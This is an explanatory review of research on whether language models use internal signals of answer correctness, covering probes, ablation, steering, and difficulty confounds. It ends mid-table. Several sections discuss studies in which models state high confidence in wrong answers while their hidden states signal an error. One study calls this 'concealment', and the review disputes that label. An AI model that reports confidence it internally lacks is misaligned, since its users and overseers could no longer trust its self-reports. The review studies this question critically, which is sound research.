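# Do language models need their internal signals of answer correctness in order to reason well, and how can ablation test it?

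## What are correctness signals, and when does a model depend on one?

A correctness signal is information inside a language model that predicts whether the answer the model is working on is right. Researchers find these signals with probes, small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Whether models use these signals is a separate and less settled question.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, word problems that need only addition, and had it write each step as an equation. Suppose one step calls for 327 + 471, and the model is about to write 898 instead of 798. A probe can flag the mistake from the model's internal state at the equals sign, but the model still writes 898 and uses it in the next step. On a set with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong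 steps, probes in the last layers told them apart with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, judging by the first digit of the sum.

Two explanations fit this case. Perhaps some later part of the model uses the signal, but too weakly or too late to correct this sum, and the model would do worse without it. Or perhaps no part of the model uses it, and the information is useful only to an observer with a probe.

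### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the hidden state. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so it produces 26 hidden states per token. Each layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it, so the hidden state after layer 20 includes the output of the first 20 layers. Reading or editing these vectors requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models or small models that researchers built for the purpose.

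To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits a classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind is linear. It gives one weight to each number in the hidden state, adds up the weighted numbers, and turns the total into a probability:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since w has as many entries as h, it also defines a direction in the space of hidden states. Scaled to length one, w is the probe's direction. The further a hidden state lies along this direction, the more confidently the probe predicts "correct". Experimenters can edit the hidden state while the model runs. Ablation deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction, and steering adds or subtracts a multiple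 of the direction.

Researchers use small probes because a powerful classifier might work out 327 + 471 for itself from the digits in the question. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives the standard reasoning that when a low-capacity probe predicts something accurately, this is evidence that the hidden states hold it in an easily accessible form. Sun and colleagues checked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. The probes could read the two numbers to be added almost perfectly at layer 5, but could read the correct sum well only in much deeper layers, which suggests that they were not simply adding the numbers.

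The usual score for a probe is AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) defines as the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, there are 10,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and an AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe scores the correct answer higher in 7,500 of them. Plain accuracy can mislead. If a model gets 95 per cent of its answers right, a probe that always predicts success is 95 per cent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

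### Monitoring and control

Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope because it detects information from outside the computation, and the model itself may not read that information. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a paper on the psychology of memory, provides terms for describing what would have to be true if the model did read it. It divides a thinking system into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or end an action. Metacognition needs both. Control depends on monitoring because it yields no information by itself, but monitoring can exist without control. One of the paper's diagrams includes a "spylike" mechanism that monitors the object level without affecting it.

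A probe can detect a correctness signal without affecting what the model does. For the Gemma sums, Sun and colleagues acted on the signal themselves: when the probe flagged a step, they added a message suggesting that the model redo it, and the model corrected up to 11.8 per cent of the flagged errors. These corrections relied on the researchers' procedure. Showing that a model has metacognition of its own would take evidence that some later computation inside the model uses the signal to change what the model does.

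A signal's accuracy is a poor guide to whether anything uses it. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people had to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly. They later recalled 49 per cent of the items. Their monitoring was inaccurate, but it still determined when they stopped studying. The reverse is just as possible in a language model, where a probe may predict correctness very accurately from a signal that doesn't affect anything the model does.

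Researchers have not agreed on a definition of metacognition for language models. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found the word used for everything from revising a draft to judging one's own competence from internal representations. Here it means only that a system tracks its own processing and acts on what it tracks. This functional definition does not imply that the system experiences anything. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, make the same distinction for much simpler systems. They trained small agents from scratch to exchange messages, and the agents learned to detect when the echo of a message did not match what they had meant to send. Wu and Xiao call this self-monitoring and explicitly suspend judgement on whether the agents feel anything.

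### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model has a correctness signal" can lead a reader to any of four conclusions:

1. Readability: a probe can predict correctness from the hidden states.
2. Necessity: removing the signal from the running model makes some outcome worse.
3. Steerability: pushing the hidden states along the signal's direction changes what the model does.
4. Leverage: pushing them along that direction makes the answers better.

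The claims need different experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts two of the main ones. Amnesic probing removes information and measures how performance changes. Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from one run into another to test whether the information there is enough to produce the behaviour. Training a probe does not measure the effect of removing information or test whether that information is sufficient.

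*Amnesic Probing* (2020), which gave the removal test its name, started from the point that a model does not necessarily need the information a probe can read from its hidden states. Under some conditions, a probe can beat chance even when its labels are linguistically meaningless. This could happen because hidden states usually carry the identity of the current word, so a probe can learn an arbitrary labelling of words that no model needs to predict text.

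An arithmetic experiment shows that a signal can be decodable without being steerable. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct calculations that included adding or subtracting two numbers, and found a direction that clearly separated the two operations. Adding that direction while the model wrote its answer did not make it switch operations. One possible reason is that a probe and a model can rely on different parts of the same hidden state. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many simpler features. The features that a truth probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12 per cent with the features that most affected the model's answer. Deleting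 features important only to the probe had a small effect, flipping 6 per cent of the answers, compared with 13 to 27 per cent for features important to both and 1 per cent for random ones.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that closely resembles the opening one, but in which leverage fails. The researchers trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a finished piece of mathematical reasoning was correct. They then steered the model away from the "error" direction as it reasoned. Accuracy rose by at most 3 percentage points, and it fell by 6 under the strongest steering. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

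The thermometer comparison is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. Kirin, whose own attempts at steering also failed to improve answers, uses a fuel gauge instead, because pushing the needle does not fill the tank. A driver may still depend on the gauge, since without it she doesn't know when to refuel and will eventually run out. In the same way, a model may depend on a correctness signal even if steering that signal doesn't improve its answers.

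The same could be true of a model that used its correctness signal to decide whether to check its work. Pushing the signal towards "correct" would not fix a wrong sum, and it would remove the model's reason to recheck it. The push should therefore do little for accuracy, or even reduce it. A failure to improve accuracy would not show whether the model relies on the signal or ignores it, and only removing the signal tests that directly.

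The other claims can hold without one another too. Quirke cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that an edit can change a model's output through a pathway that is inactive in normal running. In that case, the model is steerable along a direction it did not need. A component can also be necessary without doing the job that its readable content suggests. In one of Quirke's cases, switching off a handful of attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) damaged Qwen's clock arithmetic, and restoring the leading head's activity repaired most of the damage. That head carried broad context from the prompt, although it had looked like the place where the model stored which operation to perform. Copying its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the score of the addition answer no more than a control copy between problems with the same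 operation.

### Load-bearing for what?

A model depends on a signal for an outcome if deleting the signal makes that outcome worse, and clearly more so than deleting an equal number of random directions does. The comparison is needed because deleting anything from a hidden state may do damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) includes this comparison in a four-part test: the model contains the information, performs worse without it, loses more performance than when random information is removed, and recovers when the information is put back.

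A signal is decorative for an outcome if a probe can read it and removing it completely leaves the outcome unchanged. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an ablation that left the target information almost fully readable at one of the two layers tested. The paper draws no causal conclusion from that ablation, because a null result is evidence about use only if the ablation worked. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, extends the caution to positive results. If a new probe still finds the information after the deletion, neither a large nor a negligible drop in performance settles whether the model needed it. Many signals are therefore not known to be either load-bearing or decorative. Kirin's is one of them, since he tests what a probe can read and says that nothing in his results shows the model using it.

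Both words need an outcome attached. Three will recur:

- answer accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right;
- control of the trace, the text that a model writes while working towards its answer: whether it checks a step, backtracks or stops;
- report, which covers the confidence that the model states and whether it abstains.

A model could need a signal for either of the others without needing it for the first of these. Suppose that deleting the signal leaves the model's answers as good as before, but the model now expresses the same confidence in its right and wrong answers. Then the model needed the signal to report how likely its answers were to be right, but not to answer accurately.

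Existing results hint that a model may depend on a correctness signal for some outcomes and not others, though none of them comes from removing the signal. On report, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes steering a model's internal confidence and thereby changing its decisions to abstain. This makes it more plausible that the signal is necessary, but does not establish it. On control, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied open reasoning models, which often reach a correct intermediate answer and then keep reasoning. They ended the trace once a probe was confident enough in an intermediate answer, and saved up to 24 per cent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. Strictly, the saving shows only that the models stop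 later than the signal would allow. The models may still use the signal in part, and might reason for even longer without it.

The choice of task also limits which outcomes a test can detect. A model that must answer 327 + 471 with a single number has no trace in which to check or backtrack. If its correctness signal works only by controlling those steps, deleting the signal would not lower accuracy on this task, but it could on a long problem where the model has room to notice a mistake and go back.

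## Do hidden states show that an answer is right or wrong before the model says so?

Researchers looked for correctness signals before they turned to reasoning models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied how well models judge their own answers. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements. A reasoning trace is harder to study than a single statement because a model may write a wrong answer, reject it and then reach a right one.

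### Labelling every answer in a trace

To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues gave each intermediate answer its own label. They used six open reasoning models. Five come from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on traces from its R1 model. The other, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH and AIME (competition mathematics) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). The procedure had four steps:

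1. Split the trace into paragraphs, and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which tends to mark a fresh attempt.
2. Have a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the intermediate answer in each chunk and compare it with the true answer. A chunk without an answer joins the nearest chunk that has one.
3. Record the reasoning model's hidden state in the last layer, at the last token of each chunk.
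4. Train a probe to predict the label from that hidden state.

Suppose a trace reaches x = 12, continues "Wait, x has to be negative", and then reaches the correct answer, x = −3. The trace yields two training examples, one for x = 12, labelled wrong, and one for x = −3, labelled right.

The probe could have two layers:

p(correct) = σ(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights and constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe learn patterns that a single weighted sum cannot capture. Zhang and colleagues also tried dropping the inner layer, which leaves a linear probe. For each model and dataset pair, they took the ten probes that did best on validation data and kept the smallest. That probe was linear in 15 of the 24 pairs. Much of the signal therefore lies along a single direction, which makes it easier to delete.

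On new problems from the same dataset, most probes scored above 0.7 AUROC. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the scores were 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, but only 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, though that test contained 25 problems with 104 intermediate answers. The probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that when a probe gave answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 per cent of them were. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 pairings.

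The accuracy figures are less informative. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B was 83 per cent accurate and correctly classified 99 per cent of the right answers, but its macro F1, an average that gives the right and wrong classes equal weight, was 0.49.

The signal carried over between mathematics datasets but weakened outside them. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH. On the harder AIME problems, the two probes scored 0.76 and 0.69, and their probabilities were off by 0.25 or more on average. On the logic puzzles, they scored 0.63 and 0.56. Yuan and colleagues found a sharper drop when they tested mathematics-trained probes on ARC-Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning, with scores of 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. These probes seem to capture something about correctness in mathematics, so an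 ablation that deletes one of their directions would test only whether the model needs that mathematical signal.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write long traces. The probe did much worse on MATH than the one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. That may be true, but a strong signal does not require such training, since Sun and colleagues found one in ordinary instruction-tuned models, as did Yuan and colleagues.

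### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems, ending a trace once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6 per cent of the problems right. With a threshold of 0.85, it used about 24 per cent fewer tokens and got 88.2 per cent right, roughly two fewer problems in every 500. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19 per cent fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6 per cent.

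Any rule that stops early might achieve some of this saving, so they also tried stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. With about the same number of tokens, the fixed rule scored 82.5 per cent and the probe 87.4 per cent. The probe was therefore picking out which answers to stop at, as well as benefiting from the fact that these traces run long.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, criticise Zhang and colleagues for probing only the last layer. By then the model has already done the computation that produced the signal, so editing the hidden state there could do little to change that computation. They also note that Zhang and colleagues never edit the hidden states, so the results don't show whether the model uses the signal. Both are fair criticisms of causal claims, but they don't undermine the detection results.

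Nwadike and colleagues' objection that parts of the analysis exclude unfinished traces does affect detection. Long traces often come from hard problems, so leaving them out could remove many of the cases in which a probe would fail. The early-exit experiment allowed 10,000 tokens per problem, and when Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME problems, 56.7 per cent of its traces exceeded that limit. The early-exit result came from a different model on the easier MATH problems, so this percentage does not apply to it directly. But when training and testing the probes, Zhang and colleagues did discard traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which is why the AIME test for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B covers 25 problems instead of 30.

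Nwadike and colleagues also note that MATH was public before DeepSeek and others trained these models. A probe might partly respond to memorised answers, in which case early stopping would work less well on new problems. Memorisation is unlikely to explain every such signal, however. Nwadike and colleagues also trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic puzzles, and they could predict its final answers on puzzles whose target numbers were absent from its training.

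### Reading a sum before the model writes it

By the end of a chunk, the model has already written its answer. Sun and colleagues instead probed Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign, before it had written any digit of the result. They began with bare sums of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000. Gemma got only about 1 per cent of these wrong, and the first digit was wrong in nearly all of those cases. They built a balanced set of 800 sums from the right and wrong cases and trained detectors to predict whether the first digit would be right.

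Several of these detectors use two probes, one to predict the digit the model is about to write and the other to predict the correct digit. If the predictions differ, the detector reports an error. In the opening example, where Gemma writes 898 instead of 798, the probes would predict 8 and 7. Most of the detectors were over 90 per cent accurate in the later layers, and the results were similar for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

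This makes ablation results harder to interpret, because a correctness signal may be a mismatch between two pieces of information in the hidden state rather than a direction of its own. Deleting the information about the true digit would remove the mismatch, but it might also make the model get the sum wrong. A fall in accuracy would then show that the model needs to represent the result in order to write it down, but would be little evidence of whether it checks its answers.

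Detectors trained on standalone sums also worked inside word problems. They were about 85 per cent accurate when Gemma wrote each step as an equation, and up to 72 per cent accurate when it explained its steps in its own words. The baseline was about 50 per cent in both cases.

Sun and colleagues used a detector to trigger their corrective messages. Out of 685 equation steps, about half of them wrong, it flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. Short messages such as "That step looks suspicious" worked best, with Gemma fixing 21 of the 178 errors and keeping all 22 correct answers. After a longer message, a promise to work through the sum step by step, Gemma fixed only 11 errors. The detector would be less precise in everyday use because only about 6 per cent of Gemma's properly formatted steps are wrong, so a larger share of the flags would fall on correct ones.

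### High stated confidence in wrong answers

If a model's hidden states carry information about correctness, the model might be expected to state lower confidence in its wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues tested this on MATH problems. They had each of nine open models write complete solutions, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the answer was wrong. The probe was trained on 100 problems and tested on 200 others. It scored highest on Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.95, and between 0.72 and 0.85 on the four other models that have a score.

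They also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. One problem was to find how much milk a farmer gets in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. Qwen2.5-3B correctly found 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe put the probability of an error at 0.93.

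Yuan and colleagues call this concealment, but the ratings can't establish that the model is hiding the signal. It may never have learned to turn the signal into a number from 1 to 5. The ratings distinguish right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67, which is poor but better than chance. Having the model solve the problem five times and checking whether the answers agree takes more compute, but it scored 0.82.

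Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compared probes with stated confidence when the mistake was already in the text. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted wrong results in the earlier steps. One problem, for example, has 3 + 3 in place of 3 × 3 and carries forward 6 instead of 9. Other errors included wrong units and results that were one too high or ten times too large. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B both with and without its extended reasoning mode.

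A linear probe detected whether the text contained a planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. But its score was no better than guessing at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' own confidence scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with the highest scores were wrong about as often as those with the lowest.

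The hidden states may still contain information about the final answer. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to recognise planted errors and then tested it on failures, and a probe trained on failures might have done better. There were also few failures to test on, because a failure counted only if the model had solved the same problem without a planted error, and the models did so for only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems.

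The near-perfect detection score also calls for caution because, for Qwen2.5-3B, averaging the tokens' initial vectors gave an AUROC of about 0.91 before any layer had processed them. Those vectors depend only on which tokens are in the text, so the planted numbers must often have looked different from the correct ones. Goel and colleagues respond that the probe still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data. This rules out a separate memorised cue for each kind of error, but the kinds could still share a cue, such as numbers that are less round than correct results tend to be.

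Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded. When they had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe raised an alarm far less often, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. They take this as evidence that what the probe detects may not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

### How early does the signal appear?

For a single sum, a probe can detect the signal before the model writes the first digit, but only well into the model's computation. In the word problems, Sun and colleagues' detectors performed close to chance until about layer 15 of Gemma's 26, then improved quickly.

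Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states could predict if the next intermediate answer in a long reasoning trace would be right. They applied it at the end of each paragraph in the chunk of text leading up to that answer. The probe was about 65 per cent accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69 per cent halfway through, and 79 per cent at its best near the end. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because about 77 per cent of the intermediate answers in the training data were right, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, also rose as the answer approached.

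Yuan and colleagues make the boldest claim about timing. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read the hidden state at the end of the first reasoning step scored 0.787, which they describe as 98 per cent of its performance on the full trace. That percentage is relative to a full-trace score of 0.80, from an analysis of 89 cases. The first-step score is well below the 0.95 that they report elsewhere for the same model. It is also uncertain because there were so few cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84.

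The signal grew more over the trace in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the probe's average scores for wrong and right solutions rose from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later on, whereas in the 3B model it was widest at the start. For the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AUROC rose from 0.69 at the first step to 0.85 at the end. In the small model that Nwadike and colleagues trained, the signal was above chance early on and rose to about 0.94.

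An early score may also measure something different from a late one. At the end of the first step, the model has not given an answer and may not yet have made its mistake, so the probe can only predict whether the answer will be wrong. It could do this by detecting that the problem is hard. In the cow example, the probe read the hidden state after the model had written the wrong multiplication. A model that used this late signal could catch that particular error, but a prediction based on difficulty could at most prompt it to be more careful.

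### Do larger models have clearer signals?

Zhang and colleagues report that probes work better on larger reasoning models, but the improvement is uneven. On MATH, the probes' macro F1 for DeepSeek's Qwen-based models was 0.83 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 at 7 billion and 0.85 at 32 billion. For the Llama-based models, it rose from 0.75 at 8 billion to 0.83 at 70 billion.

Yuan and colleagues found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores were high at 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and were high again at 32 and 72 billion. Four of the nine models have only a cross-validated score, which comes from repeatedly training on 80 of the 100 training problems and testing on the remaining 20.

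| Model | Problems solved | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on 200 separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

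The cross-validated scores are unreliable for comparing models of different sizes. Yuan and colleagues used them to choose the best layer for each model, which tends to inflate them, and with 100 problems they can vary a lot by chance. On separate problems, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and rose from 0.70 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors, which are harder to separate from correct work. Another possible explanation is that some solutions were cut off. The 72-billion-parameter model unexpectedly solved only 33 per cent of the problems, while the 3-billion one solved 53 per cent. The experiments limited solutions to 512 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others. If the larger models wrote longer solutions, more of those solutions may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. They would count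 as wrong, and a probe reading the last token could identify them just by detecting that the text stops in the middle. This would explain both the low accuracy and the high AUROC of the two largest models. Scoring only the solutions that reach an answer would test this explanation.

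## Do the probes read correctness, or difficulty and wording?

A probe can predict whether an answer will be right without detecting anything about that answer. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a probe that only detects difficulty will still score well. Deleting its direction from the model's activations would remove information about difficulty. Accuracy might then fall because the model stopped spending extra reasoning on hard problems, or hold steady because a separate error signal was still intact. Neither result would show whether the model relies on monitoring its own answers, so researchers need to rule out explanations like difficulty before they delete the direction.

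### How difficulty alone produces a high score

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe that detects only which question it is looking at gives every attempt at the easy question a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. With ten right and ten wrong answers in total, there are 100 pairs to compare:

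| Right answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Right answer |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong answer |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

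Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general rule:

AUROC over all attempts = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem, which is 0.18 in the example. If a study collects only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC is no evidence that the probe detects anything about a particular attempt.

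Difficulty alone can also predict correctness well in real data. Bulut scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. The score used nothing from the solution itself, and for 92 per cent of the problems it was based on a single other attempt. Its AUROC was still 0.873, which is within the range that studies of hidden-state probes report.

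Controlling for human ratings of difficulty would not be enough, because what is hard for people may not be hard for the model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) probed several open models at the end of the prompt, on competition problems whose difficulty scores were based on students' results. The hidden states carried information about both how hard a problem was for people and how often the model solved it. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's estimate predicted its failures better than the human scores did.

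### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The most direct control is to compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues had models solve 50 problems five times each and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. They used Cohen's d to measure the gap between the probe's error scores for wrong and right solutions. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

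| Model | d | Average error score, wrong | Average error score, right | Mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.561 | 0.363 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.391 | 0.154 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.278 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.502 | 0.454 | 18 |

Yuan and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.83 in their text, but their table lists 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B and nothing above 0.69. For the other three models, the probe seems to detect something about the individual solution, but the effect is modest. If two groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. By comparison, the probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95 across problems.

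For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model Yuan and colleagues tested, d was −0.30, so wrong solutions had lower error scores on average. They describe this as a weaker effect and attribute it to having only 14 mixed problems. The result is too uncertain to show a reversal (p = 0.447), but it doesn't support a signal about individual solutions in the kind of model most likely to check its work.

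These comparisons used complete solutions, which may already contain a visible mistake. Bulut notes that Yuan and colleagues did not apply the control to their first-step probe, which is the basis for their claim of early awareness.

Bulut did apply it to a similar early signal, using a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 solutions each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 that David reported for a comparable probe in 2025. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions, the probe scored 0.496, and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

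A probe trained to separate successful from failed attempts at the same problem did slightly better, peaking at 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems. In two of these, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to answer without reasoning.

This evidence covers only early positions in mathematical reasoning, and Bulut read the hidden states from a compressed copy of the model. It does not settle what probes detect after an intermediate answer, where Zhang and colleagues placed theirs. Bulut predicts that the scores of those probes would also shrink substantially under a within-problem test. Zhang and colleagues' traces could be used for such a test, since a single trace can contain both wrong and right answers to the same problem.

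### Is the signal already in the text?

Two solutions to the same problem still differ in wording, so a probe may respond to phrases that tend to accompany mistakes. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on only the text of the first reasoning step. For Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 0.590, while the probe, which reads the hidden states, scored 0.787. They take the gap as evidence that the model conceals its awareness of errors.

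Their text classifier is a weak baseline, however. It uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a passage, gives more weight to rare ones and ignores their order, so it represents "12 − 7 = 5" and "7 − 12 = 5" identically. It also has to learn which words go with errors from a small set of examples, whereas the probe reads the output of a network that has already learned much about language and mathematics. The probe may do better only because detecting these errors takes a more capable model. A better comparison would fine-tune another language model to predict correctness from the same text. If that model matched the probe, the information would be available in the text, and the claim that it is concealed would fail.

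Kirin made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers several times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning in attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a TF-IDF text classifier and 0.770 for DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model. But the text classifiers' scores varied widely. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.552, and DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each attempt by the first final answer it gave instead of the last. So a low score from one text classifier is weak evidence that the text lacks information about correctness.

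Kirin also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, using a second set of logic questions. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty, but the TF-IDF classifier did about as well, at 75 per cent. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt usually reached its answer sooner. The probe favoured the right attempt in 76 per cent of the pairs where this happened and 52 per cent of the rest, so it may have been detecting how soon an attempt reached its answer. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

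Even if a text reader matches the probe, the model might still use the signal, because it also processes its own text and could detect an error from it. For ablation, the key question is whether the direction represents the error itself or a habit that often accompanies errors, such as answering quickly.

### Removing the effect of prompt length

When a rival explanation involves a measurable feature, such as prompt length, researchers can use residualisation, which removes the part of the hidden states that the feature predicts. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks. The probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first program would pass the tests.

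For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted the number from the prompt's length, then subtracted the prediction:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × length)

Here hⱼ is one number in the hidden state, and aⱼ and bⱼ come from the training tasks. A new probe trained on what remained after the subtraction scored 0.842, compared with 0.881 before it. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, and more flexible models using only length did no better.

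Prompt length therefore explains little of the signal, at least linearly. Difficulty could still explain much of it. Di Cicco collected only the first attempt at each task and did not control for difficulty, although the tasks ranged from easy to hard. Each program was also limited to 1,024 tokens, so the probe might have scored well partly by predicting which tasks needed long programs.

A broader set of prompt features can account for more of the signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested classifiers that predicted correctness from a question's words, length, subject and rough difficulty category. On one set of factual questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise. On two other datasets, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states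 added 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's margin on the same data. The same control may therefore account for the signal in one model but leave most of it unexplained in another.

### Could the probe have memorised its labels?

A probe may also succeed because it is powerful enough to learn the task itself, even if the hidden states contribute little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word had an arbitrary label that a probe could only memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

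| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
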